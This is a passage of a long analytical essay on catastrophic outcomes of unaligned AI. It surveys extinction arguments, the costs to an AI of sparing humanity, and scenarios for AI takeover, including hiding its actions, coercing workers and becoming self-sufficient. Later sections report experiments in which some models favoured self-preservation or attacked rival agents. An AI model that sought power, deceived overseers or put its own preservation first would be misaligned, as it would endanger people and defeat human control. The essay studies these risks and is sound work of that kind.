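# Extinction and the Other Possible Outcomes of Unaligned AI

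## What counts as extinction, disempowerment, mass suffering or a distorted future?

Unaligned AI is artificial intelligence that pursues goals other than the ones people meant it to have. A very capable system of this kind could cause a catastrophe. Writers on the subject most often name human extinction, but people might instead survive and permanently lose control of their future. The AI might also cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, or life might go on in reasonable comfort in a world that has lost most of what could have made it valuable.

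### Paperclips, goals and resources

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the standard illustration of unaligned optimization, the capable pursuit of a goal that differs from what people want. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It can do this without hating people or malfunctioning, because it is doing very well what its goal calls for.

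The difference can be much smaller than in the paperclip case. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that an AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. Immediately after the paperclip example, Bostrom described a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

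Two theses explain why people take such a story seriously. The first is the orthogonality thesis. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which can serve any end. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are easy to build.

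The second is instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually achieve more of it by staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged and acquiring more matter, energy and computing power. Even a modest goal gives little protection. An AI that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them, as long as this didn't interfere with anything it valued more.

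Thorstad disputes how much the second thesis shows, and splits it into claims of increasing strength. One is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger one is that agents would therefore seek power. This does not follow, because agents have several goals at once, and some of those goals can rule out ways of gaining power. For example, Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. As part of his case, he reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, refused in conversation to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, but a chat reply is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power.

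Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He modelled an agent that maximizes expected utility as it moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and he drew the agent's goals at random to represent ignorance about them. He found that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals, so the thesis often predicts little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, such as the AI in the paperclip story, so these limits matter least where the stakes are highest. The result does not answer Thorstad's main objection, because developers do not draw an AI's goals at random, and training might instil the same scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

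An agent's reasons to acquire resources extend beyond the Earth. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes self-copying spacecraft, known as von Neumann probes, which would let a technologically mature agent settle much of the observable universe after one successful launch. The settled region would grow as a rough sphere until the accelerating expansion of the universe carried the remaining matter out of reach. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and use within that limit. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If those figures are even roughly right, the eight billion people now alive are a tiny fraction of those who might ever live.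 An outcome that spares all of them can therefore still lose nearly all of the future's potential value, and if an outcome killed them all, their deaths would be a small part of the total loss.

### Classifying the ways to fail

In 2002, a year before the paperclips, Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition admits disasters with survivors. He sorted the outcomes into four classes:

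- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a far more capable successor civilization.
- **Shrieks:** posthumanity arrives, but only as a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses all, or all but a tiny part, of what people value.

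A badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in this scheme, in which Bostrom ordered each list roughly by likelihood. It is fourth among the bangs, where its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and second among the shrieks, where it takes over and puts its faulty goals into effect. The idea that one cause could lead to either extinction or a bad survival has therefore been around since the field's basic terms were introduced.

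His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced the names and organized the classes around technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilization has almost as much control over nature as physics allows. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed form. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them. Unaligned AI fits extinction and flawed realization best. Stagnation is a poor fit because a superintelligence with ambitious goals would probably reach technological maturity itself, with or without people.

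*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes permanent. The world has no humans after extinction, no civilization after an unrecoverable collapse, and a civilization in a terrible form in an unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the last two: a ruined environment that reduces people to foraging forever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

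All these definitions depend on whose future counts. An AI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so on a strict reading the outcome would not meet the first half of Bostrom's 2002 definition. To address this, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that any definition based on extinction should refer to the premature extinction of intelligent and sentient life that began on Earth, where sentience is the capacity for experience. On this view, replacing humans with AI need not be a catastrophe, impartially considered, if the AI is both intelligent and sentient. Even a takeover by AI without experience might not be one, if that AI created many other beings with good lives. Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, quotes a similar caution from Ord, who does not use "humanity" to exclude successors to our species.

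It is clearer to let extinction mean only that every human being is dead, and to ask separately how much value the future holds afterwards, since that value would not help the people who die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) also starts from the biological fact, and distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction is the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. In irreversible civilizational collapse, humans may remain alive, but the capacity needed to preserve or restore a viable human civilization is permanently lost. In permanent human disempowerment, humans permanently lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it.

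The last two definitions depend mainly on permanence. People often hand decisions to machines without losing the ability to take them back, and a society may spend centuries in ruins and still recover. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) likewise distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect something like a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of long-run severity. Survivors of a plague that killed nine people in ten might rebuild within a few centuries, while a healthy and prosperous population might permanently lose the ability to decide anything that matters. Gradual delegation can cause that kind of disempowerment without a disaster. The outcomes can also overlap, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that multiplying the chances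 of escaping each one does not, in general, give the chance of escaping all three. Anyone comparing forecasts first has to check which outcome each forecaster had in mind.

### Futures worse than nothing

Sotala and Gloor argue that some futures would be worse than an empty universe. The classifications so far mostly measure how much good is lost, which makes an empty universe look like the worst case. Earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly considered literal extinction or "value extinction", in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI runs the future by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Both outcomes have zero value, but many people believe that some fates are worse than death. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illness, a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than dying. Sotala and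 Gloor concede that such answers are predictions by people who may never have lived in those conditions, and point to voluntary euthanasia as firmer evidence. If one person's life can be worse than no life, then so can a civilization's. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks had a column for "hellish" severity with no concrete outcome in it, and Sotala and Gloor added a "global hellscape".

"Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. It distinguishes three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, and their suffering alone exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, lives made up mostly of suffering outnumber mostly happy ones at some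 point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, lives made up mostly of suffering are the more numerous across everyone who will ever live.

The last two rely on a crude scoring system that counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and non-existence as 0, so a mildly miserable life counts the same as one of constant torture. A future of the first kind could contain more suffering than all of history and still have positive value overall if it also contained enough happy lives, on views that let happiness compensate for suffering. An s-risk is therefore not always a future of negative value, although the worst s-risks are.

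### Four outcomes and three meanings of "main"

Three questions separate the four outcomes: whether people are alive, who holds power, and whether the long-run future has high, near-zero or negative value.

| Outcome | Are people alive? | Who holds power? | Value of the long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | AI, or no one | Near zero, unless whatever replaces people has good or bad lives of its own |
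| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, many or few | AI | Near zero beside what was possible, unless the AI happens to use its power well |
| Suffering on a vast scale | Perhaps; the victims may be other minds | Usually AI | Negative, where suffering outweighs the good |
| Distorted future | Yes, or their successors | People, successors or AI | Above zero, but a small part of what was possible |

An outcome can fit more than one row. An AI might kill everyone and then create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer, which would be both extinction and an s-risk. Disempowerment and a distorted future often coincide too, but people can also keep all the power and choose to build a distorted future, as in Bostrom's false utopia if its inhabitants remained in charge.

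"The main failure" is also ambiguous. It can mean the most probable failure, the one that kills the most people alive today, or the one that destroys the most value over the whole future.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose an unaligned AI has taken control of the world. There is a 60% chance that it leaves everyone alive on Earth, with no say over what happens beyond it, and turns the rest of the reachable universe into paperclips. There is a 30% chance that it kills everyone and makes the paperclips anyway, and a 10% chance that it spares people but fills space with minds that suffer. If the best possible future scores 100 and an empty universe scores 0, the first two outcomes both score about 0, because one inhabited planet adds so little. Suppose the third scores −100.

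Disempowerment is then the most probable failure. Extinction is the only one of the three that causes deaths, eight billion of them. Mass suffering would lose the most long-run value, at 200 points. Extinction and disempowerment would each lose 100, despite the difference of eight billion deaths.

Multiplying each loss by its probability changes the order again. Disempowerment now has the largest expected loss of value, at 60 points, followed by extinction at 30 and suffering at 20. But the score of −100 for a universe full of suffering was arbitrary. With a score of −1,000 and the same probabilities and death tolls, the expected loss from suffering would be 110, the largest of the three.

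## Why would an AI indifferent to people wipe them out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have made the best-known case that an AI set on filling the universe with paperclips would not leave the Earth alone, though in principle it could. Soares collected the basic arguments in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The two then wrote a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and answered further questions online. In one answer, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone by consuming the Earth for resources in pursuit of some other end. They do not claim certainty. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life and leave him paralysed.

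### Fuel, sunlight and rivals

Soares begins with a nearby source of energy, living things. They store a lot of it, which is why animals eat them. He recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere (everything alive on Earth) yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that burned it could think faster, finish its designs earlier and launch its space probes sooner, and every delay shrinks the cosmic endowment (the resources in the universe it could ever reach).

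Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy even though the Sun holds vastly more, because it can take both and will collect any energy that yields more than it takes to collect. The reasoning is sound, but the gain is tiny. By Soares's figure, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on the planet. Earth catches only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the whole biosphere equals less than a thousandth of a second of the Sun's total output. That energy would hardly matter to an AI that already had the Sun, though it might to one still confined to Earth.

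An AI could also kill people indirectly. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star, which is a standard guess at how an advanced civilization would grow. Another proposal is to lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants. Either project would leave the Earth with little sunlight unless the builder took care to preserve it, and people could freeze. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth is would orbit faster, so it would be hard to keep a gap between them lined up with the Earth. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which could make the planet fatally hot unless the builder aimed it elsewhere.

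Heat could kill people well before any of that. Computers and factories turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an early AI boiling off the oceans as coolant. A much smaller industry would be enough to kill people. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed. If industry on Earth released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would climb from about 15°C to about 70°C. Humanity now uses around one six-thousandth of the energy needed to do that, so reaching that level would take roughly thirteen doublings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction considerably less likely than Soares does, agreed with him on this point in a comment under Soares's post, calling a climate ruined by rapid industrialization a more important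 and more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere.

Soares's last argument is that the AI would have a reason to kill people on purpose. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them all forever while they tried to evade it. This is less convincing than the argument from side effects. One commenter replied that an AI this capable could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, without using many resources compared with those needed to feed them. Destroying the few factories that make advanced chips would also set back any rival project without killing many people. Soares's argument is stronger for an AI that has barely won and cannot yet spare the guards.

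### Horses, cows and the limits of trade

People could kill all the world's cows. Soares argues that they haven't because nobody can yet take a cow apart and reassemble the pieces into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse. The number of horses similarly fell dramatically once cars replaced them, and those that remain are there largely because some people enjoy having them around.

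Being useful to an AI would not guarantee people good lives either. Dineen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a student's summary of part of the book, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss chickens. People keep breeding chickens because no technology has replaced them, and the birds live poorly. In their *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general claim behind these comparisons, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

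Economists think trade can survive a huge gap in ability because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 circuits or sort 100 crates of scrap, while a person can design one circuit or sort 10 crates. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up one circuit for every crate it sorts, while the person gives up only a tenth of a circuit. If the AI trades half a circuit for each crate the person sorts, both come out ahead, and the same reasoning holds however large the gap becomes.

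Comparative advantage does not guarantee that a person can earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that people would always have something worth doing, but argues that this is not enough for them to flourish, citing the horses that engines replaced. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that horses were a special case. It argues that engines could replace horses almost perfectly, whereas people and AIs have different strengths, and that horses, unlike people, could not use new technology to become more productive. It adds that people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the gains on things that other people make.

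These are decent reasons to expect wages to hold up in an economy that people still run. They offer little reassurance if nobody controls the AI, and the point about ownership fails completely. Comparative advantage also assumes a fixed set of trading partners. The AI in the example gains from hiring the person only if the person would otherwise be idle. If it can use the person's land, energy and materials to build a machine that sorts 100 crates an hour, it gains more by replacing the person. This is why Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

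An AI might also steal from people instead of trading with them. People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing worth buying and a person could take it if they did. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, calls this reasoning broadly wrong. The comparison leaves out that people cannot talk to ants or make agreements with them, whereas AI systems can already do both with people. But being able to bargain would help people only if a more powerful AI had some reason to bargain instead of steal.

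In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have a reason to leave human property alone. They would need stable property rights among themselves, and any AI that seized human property, even when this was easy, would make the others fear that they might be next. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They say nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief, and AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore that of humans without contradiction. They add that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly design a third AI that both sides trusted, and that people would lack the skill to take part in either.

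History supports Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. European colonists took land on several continents while property law at home remained secure. But the colonists and the people they dispossessed had not grown up under the same legal system. If AIs began by holding property under the same laws as people, through the same banks and courts, they might find it harder to separate human property from AI property. Assadi's argument also requires several AIs of comparable strength. Yudkowsky and Soares think it quite possible that one AI will get far enough ahead to control everything, in which case it would have no other AIs to reassure.

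### What the argument proves

The case for extinction comes down to one comparison. Let *v* be the value that the AI places on people's survival for its own sake, *t* what it gains from their work and trade, and *k* what it would have to spend on killing them. Let *r* be what it gains by using the Earth and the Sun without regard for people, and *g* what it saves by not having to guard against any rival they might build. The AI leaves people alive only if

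*v* + *t* + *k* > *r* + *g*.

Total indifference makes *v* zero. Suppose the AI also has total power, so nobody can resist it and it can build a better machine for any job people do. Then *t* and *k* are also zero, or close to it. (When people die as a by-product of industry, *k* is zero anyway, because the AI spends nothing on killing them.) The left side is now zero and the right side is positive, so people die no matter how small the gain is.

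This also requires that more resources help the AI achieve its goals, a condition Soares mentions in passing. An AI that could achieve all its goals inside one warehouse would have little use for the Sun. Instrumental convergence is the reason to think that most goals would benefit from more resources than that, though Thorstad's objection about competing goals applies here too.

Given those conditions, the conclusion is hard to avoid. In its review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the magazine The Argument agrees that it would be "game over" if people built a superintelligence that could carry out long-term plans and had no specific preference for their living happily ever after. This reasoning does not show that an AI would be totally indifferent. Soares acknowledged this repeatedly in the comments under his post, saying that he had set out only to explain why an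 indifferent AI would kill people. He believes that AIs will be indifferent, because he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. But that is a separate claim, and it matters a great deal because if *r* and *g* are a minute share of everything the AI has, even a very small *v* would change the outcome.

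### Could an AI kill everyone?

The assumption that an AI would have total power also needs defending. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an article by Michael Vermeer in Scientific American, describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examined one part of it. They studied whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilization as success. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate.

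Vermeer's team judged nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch every one of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Pandemics worried them more. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but the team could not rule out extinction by pandemic. The main obstacle they saw was that an AI would also have to reach isolated communities that had cut themselves off. They thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles, but that deliberate interference with the climate on a huge scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called such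 interference a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they could not say what AI would contribute to it.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating once nobody was left to maintain it. He added that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

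That is compatible with Soares's view that people would die as a side effect, because the RAND study and Soares describe different stages. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could exterminate people in roughly today's world, using dangers that people already recognize. Soares describes an AI that has already won and is building industry on the scale of a planet or a star. The RAND study doesn't suggest that people could survive the loss of the Sun, but it does give reason to think a single sudden attack is less likely to kill everyone.

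The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), criticized the study along these lines. It saw no reason for an advanced AI to limit itself to three methods that human analysts had thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI with that kind of control could bring about extinction by any means and take as long as it liked. The example does show that an invader can gain control by killing a small share of the population. It is weaker evidence about what follows, since the great majority of the Dutch population survived the occupation, and Germany had uses for Dutch workers and factories.

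### An AI that still needs people

An AI would also have uses for workers, at least for a while. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied that killing everyone in a world like today's would be suicide for the AI. People run the power stations and replace broken parts. The specialized chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other firms have struggled to copy it.

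An AI might work out how to do all of this by itself, but it could not be sure of success without practice. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead coerce or persuade the engineers, but there are many of them, in many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not mind dying along with its victims, but it would also have much less reason to seize the world's resources, so the usual argument for extinction would not apply to it. One reader objected that the AI Impacts post overstates the obstacles because it doesn't seriously try to solve them from the AI's position.

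The larger weakness is that AIs' dependence on people need not last. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, mines and power plants, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would not survive either. Cotra thinks AIs might reach it within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She also expects companies to automate the whole supply chain because it will be profitable. If she is right, AIs would not have to practise running it in secret, because people would pay for the practice and encourage it.

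In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years until AI no longer needs people, with less than a 10% chance that this happens within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never does. He has spent years reporting on robots, and has seen working prototypes take far longer to spread than expected. Six years after he visited a company whose small delivery robots already worked well, the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. A humanoid robot would need hands as good as a person's and would have to work for years without expensive repairs. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories.

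Cotra answers that AIs will have trained on much of that unwritten knowledge by then and will quickly learn the rest by trial and error. She suspects that today's robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their physical design. Superintelligent systems might also bypass robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Their disagreement is mostly about factories and hardware, so rapid progress in AI reasoning would not settle it by itself.

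Even on Lee's timetable, AIs' dependence on people would not prevent a takeover. Cotra thinks AIs could control the world while people went on doing essential physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers, too many to hold at gunpoint. Once the number falls into the thousands or hundreds, she warns, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. But as long as the AI needs anyone, killing everyone would defeat its own purposes. In the earlier comparison, *t* is enormous at first and shrinks as automation spreads.

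### Cooperation, avoidance and total power

Some sceptics expect a misaligned AI to leave people alone even once it is extremely capable. They point out that very unequal creatures with conflicting interests usually coexist. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys seem to help the wolves find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and most people ignore plankton. Greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to exterminate people, but also easier to work with them or keep out of their way. These sceptics therefore see no reason to expect extermination to become more common as the gap in ability grows.

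Each of these comparisons is weaker for an AI with total power. Humans protect bees because pollination is hard to replace, but an AI that could build a better machine for every task would not have that reason to protect people. It might keep people in case they proved useful later, but stored records of their brains could serve much of that purpose without keeping eight billion people alive. Rival companies and criminal gangs often prefer sharing a market to fighting over it, but largely because the other side can hit back. Jellyfish and plankton are safe mainly because nobody has wanted all of the sea for something else. Where people did want the land, as in the rainforests, many species died out even though nobody set out to kill them. Most creatures that humans ignore live where human industry has barely reached, so the many peaceful cases are poor evidence about an AI whose industry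 reaches everywhere.

The sceptics have a better case if the AI has modest goals. An AI whose only goal was to master the board game Go, or to make art for its own enjoyment, might have little effect on human life. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that more computers would make it better at Go, which leads back to the dispute over instrumental convergence.

Cooperation is also much more plausible before any AI has total power. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, treats that earlier period as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if they kept the peace, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could build a long series of small, profitable exchanges that neither would want to lose. This makes sense while people can still hurt an AI or do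 something useful for it. Once they can do neither, the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the AI wouldn't risk anything by attacking or gain anything by keeping the peace.

AIs might reach that position without being much cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, assumed that someone builds an AI around 2036 that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do from a computer. Using a published estimate of the costs, he calculated that the computing power needed to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, and they might soon number in the billions. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries would be little help if the AIs on every side were willing to coordinate with each other against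 people. He assumes they are willing in order to explore what would follow, and his calculation gives no evidence that they would be. He also counts people being enslaved or forcibly contained as defeat, so an AI could win in his sense and leave them alive. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

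Even if people and AIs reached a settlement early on, it would have to last as people became less and less necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it could. They imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to carry out the mice's decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how the arrangement would break down, but they expect the humans to end up with almost all the power.

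## Would an AI that cared slightly about people let them live?

Christiano agreed with Soares about the danger of industrial heat, but he thinks Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* passes over the most important question. In a comment on the post, he accepted that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for resources. But he argued that those resources are such a small part of what the AI would eventually own that even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh the gain. If he is right, people's survival depends mainly on whether the AI cares about them a little, a possibility the post covers in only a few lines.

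### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. Industry that grew as fast as possible would make the Earth unlivable for people, and he guessed that keeping it livable would slow the AI down by something closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources.

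A rough calculation shows that waiting a month would put very little of the universe out of reach. The farthest galaxies that a probe leaving today could reach are about 16 billion light years away. Because the universe is expanding, that limit shrinks by roughly one light year for each year the probe waits. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses about three parts in 16 billion, or one part in five billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 64 billion.

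Christiano converted such fractions into money. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100 a year for all of humanity. One part in 64 billion is about $1,600. He observed that human societies would readily spend more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting well-known gods who they are fairly sure don't exist.

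Leaving people their land and sunlight would hardly reduce the resources an AI could reach. Probes travelling at close to the speed of light could reach billions of galaxies with around a hundred billion stars each, or more than 10^20 stars in total. Leaving people the entire Sun would lose the AI one star, while launching the probes a month later would lose it at least 1.5 billion.

An AI could also spare people without sparing the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that it might boil the oceans but keep people alive in shelters, which would delay it only while it built them and moved everyone in. It might use even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of its total, by scanning people's brains and running the scans as software, known as uploads. It is debatable whether uploading counts as survival. Greenblatt counts it only if the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. On a biological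 definition, humans would be extinct in a world containing only uploads, even if the uploads were content.

In the previous section's comparison, these estimates put *r*, the AI's gain from using the Earth and the Sun without regard for people, at something like a hundred-billionth of all it could have. For an AI with secure control, *g*, the saving from not having to guard against human rivals, is tiny too. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep humanity's chance of seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. So *v*, the value the AI places on people's survival, can be small but must be above zero for the AI to let them live.

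### Traces of human values

Training is the most obvious source of such a value. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano expects this to produce messy preferences, and sees many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilization that made it. He could accept a 50% chance of that happening, but thinks 10% is too low.

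Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, and that they lack the drives for survival and dominance that living things evolved. The first argument is incomplete, because a model can learn what people value without being motivated by it, much as an atheist can know a lot about what believers think God wants.

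In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models value. They gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred, requiring a single-letter answer. They also swapped the order of the options. They then looked for a set of scores for the outcomes that would account for the choices. These scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models.

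To compare human lives, the team varied the number of people in each description and fitted a curve to the scores, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of people and *a* and *b* are constants for each group. They then used the curves to calculate how many people from one group scored the same as a given number from another. In GPT-4o's scores, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. GPT-4o's own wellbeing also scored higher than that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs scored higher than that of certain people.

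This evidence gives some support to both sides. An AI that traded lives at any exchange rate would not be wholly indifferent to them, and Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models mostly disfavoured gaining power by force. On the other hand, OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted a model that valued some nationalities ten times as highly as others, so even if training leaves traces of human values, it can also distort them.

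The evidence is thin in either case, because a model loses nothing by giving a one-letter answer. GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if someone asked it directly. When models could answer freely, the largest ones chose the option that scored highest for them only a little over 60% of the time. A current model would very likely agree to give up a billionth of the universe to save humanity, but nobody can yet test whether a far more capable successor would do it.

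These tendencies are unstable in behavioural tests. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of AI agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions presented the situation as a game. These figures match five trials in six and one in six, so the experiment was small. GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, never attacked.

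In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 142 longer scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, the agents put their own preservation ahead of what the person needed in 26.4% of episodes. That counts against Heylighen's claim that language models have no drive to preserve themselves, unless the agents were only imitating human characters who do. The rate was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both made by Google. Neither experiment put human lives at stake. A tendency that varies this much between two models from one company is also a poor guide to how an AI that can redesign itself would behave.

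### Why a low price is not enough

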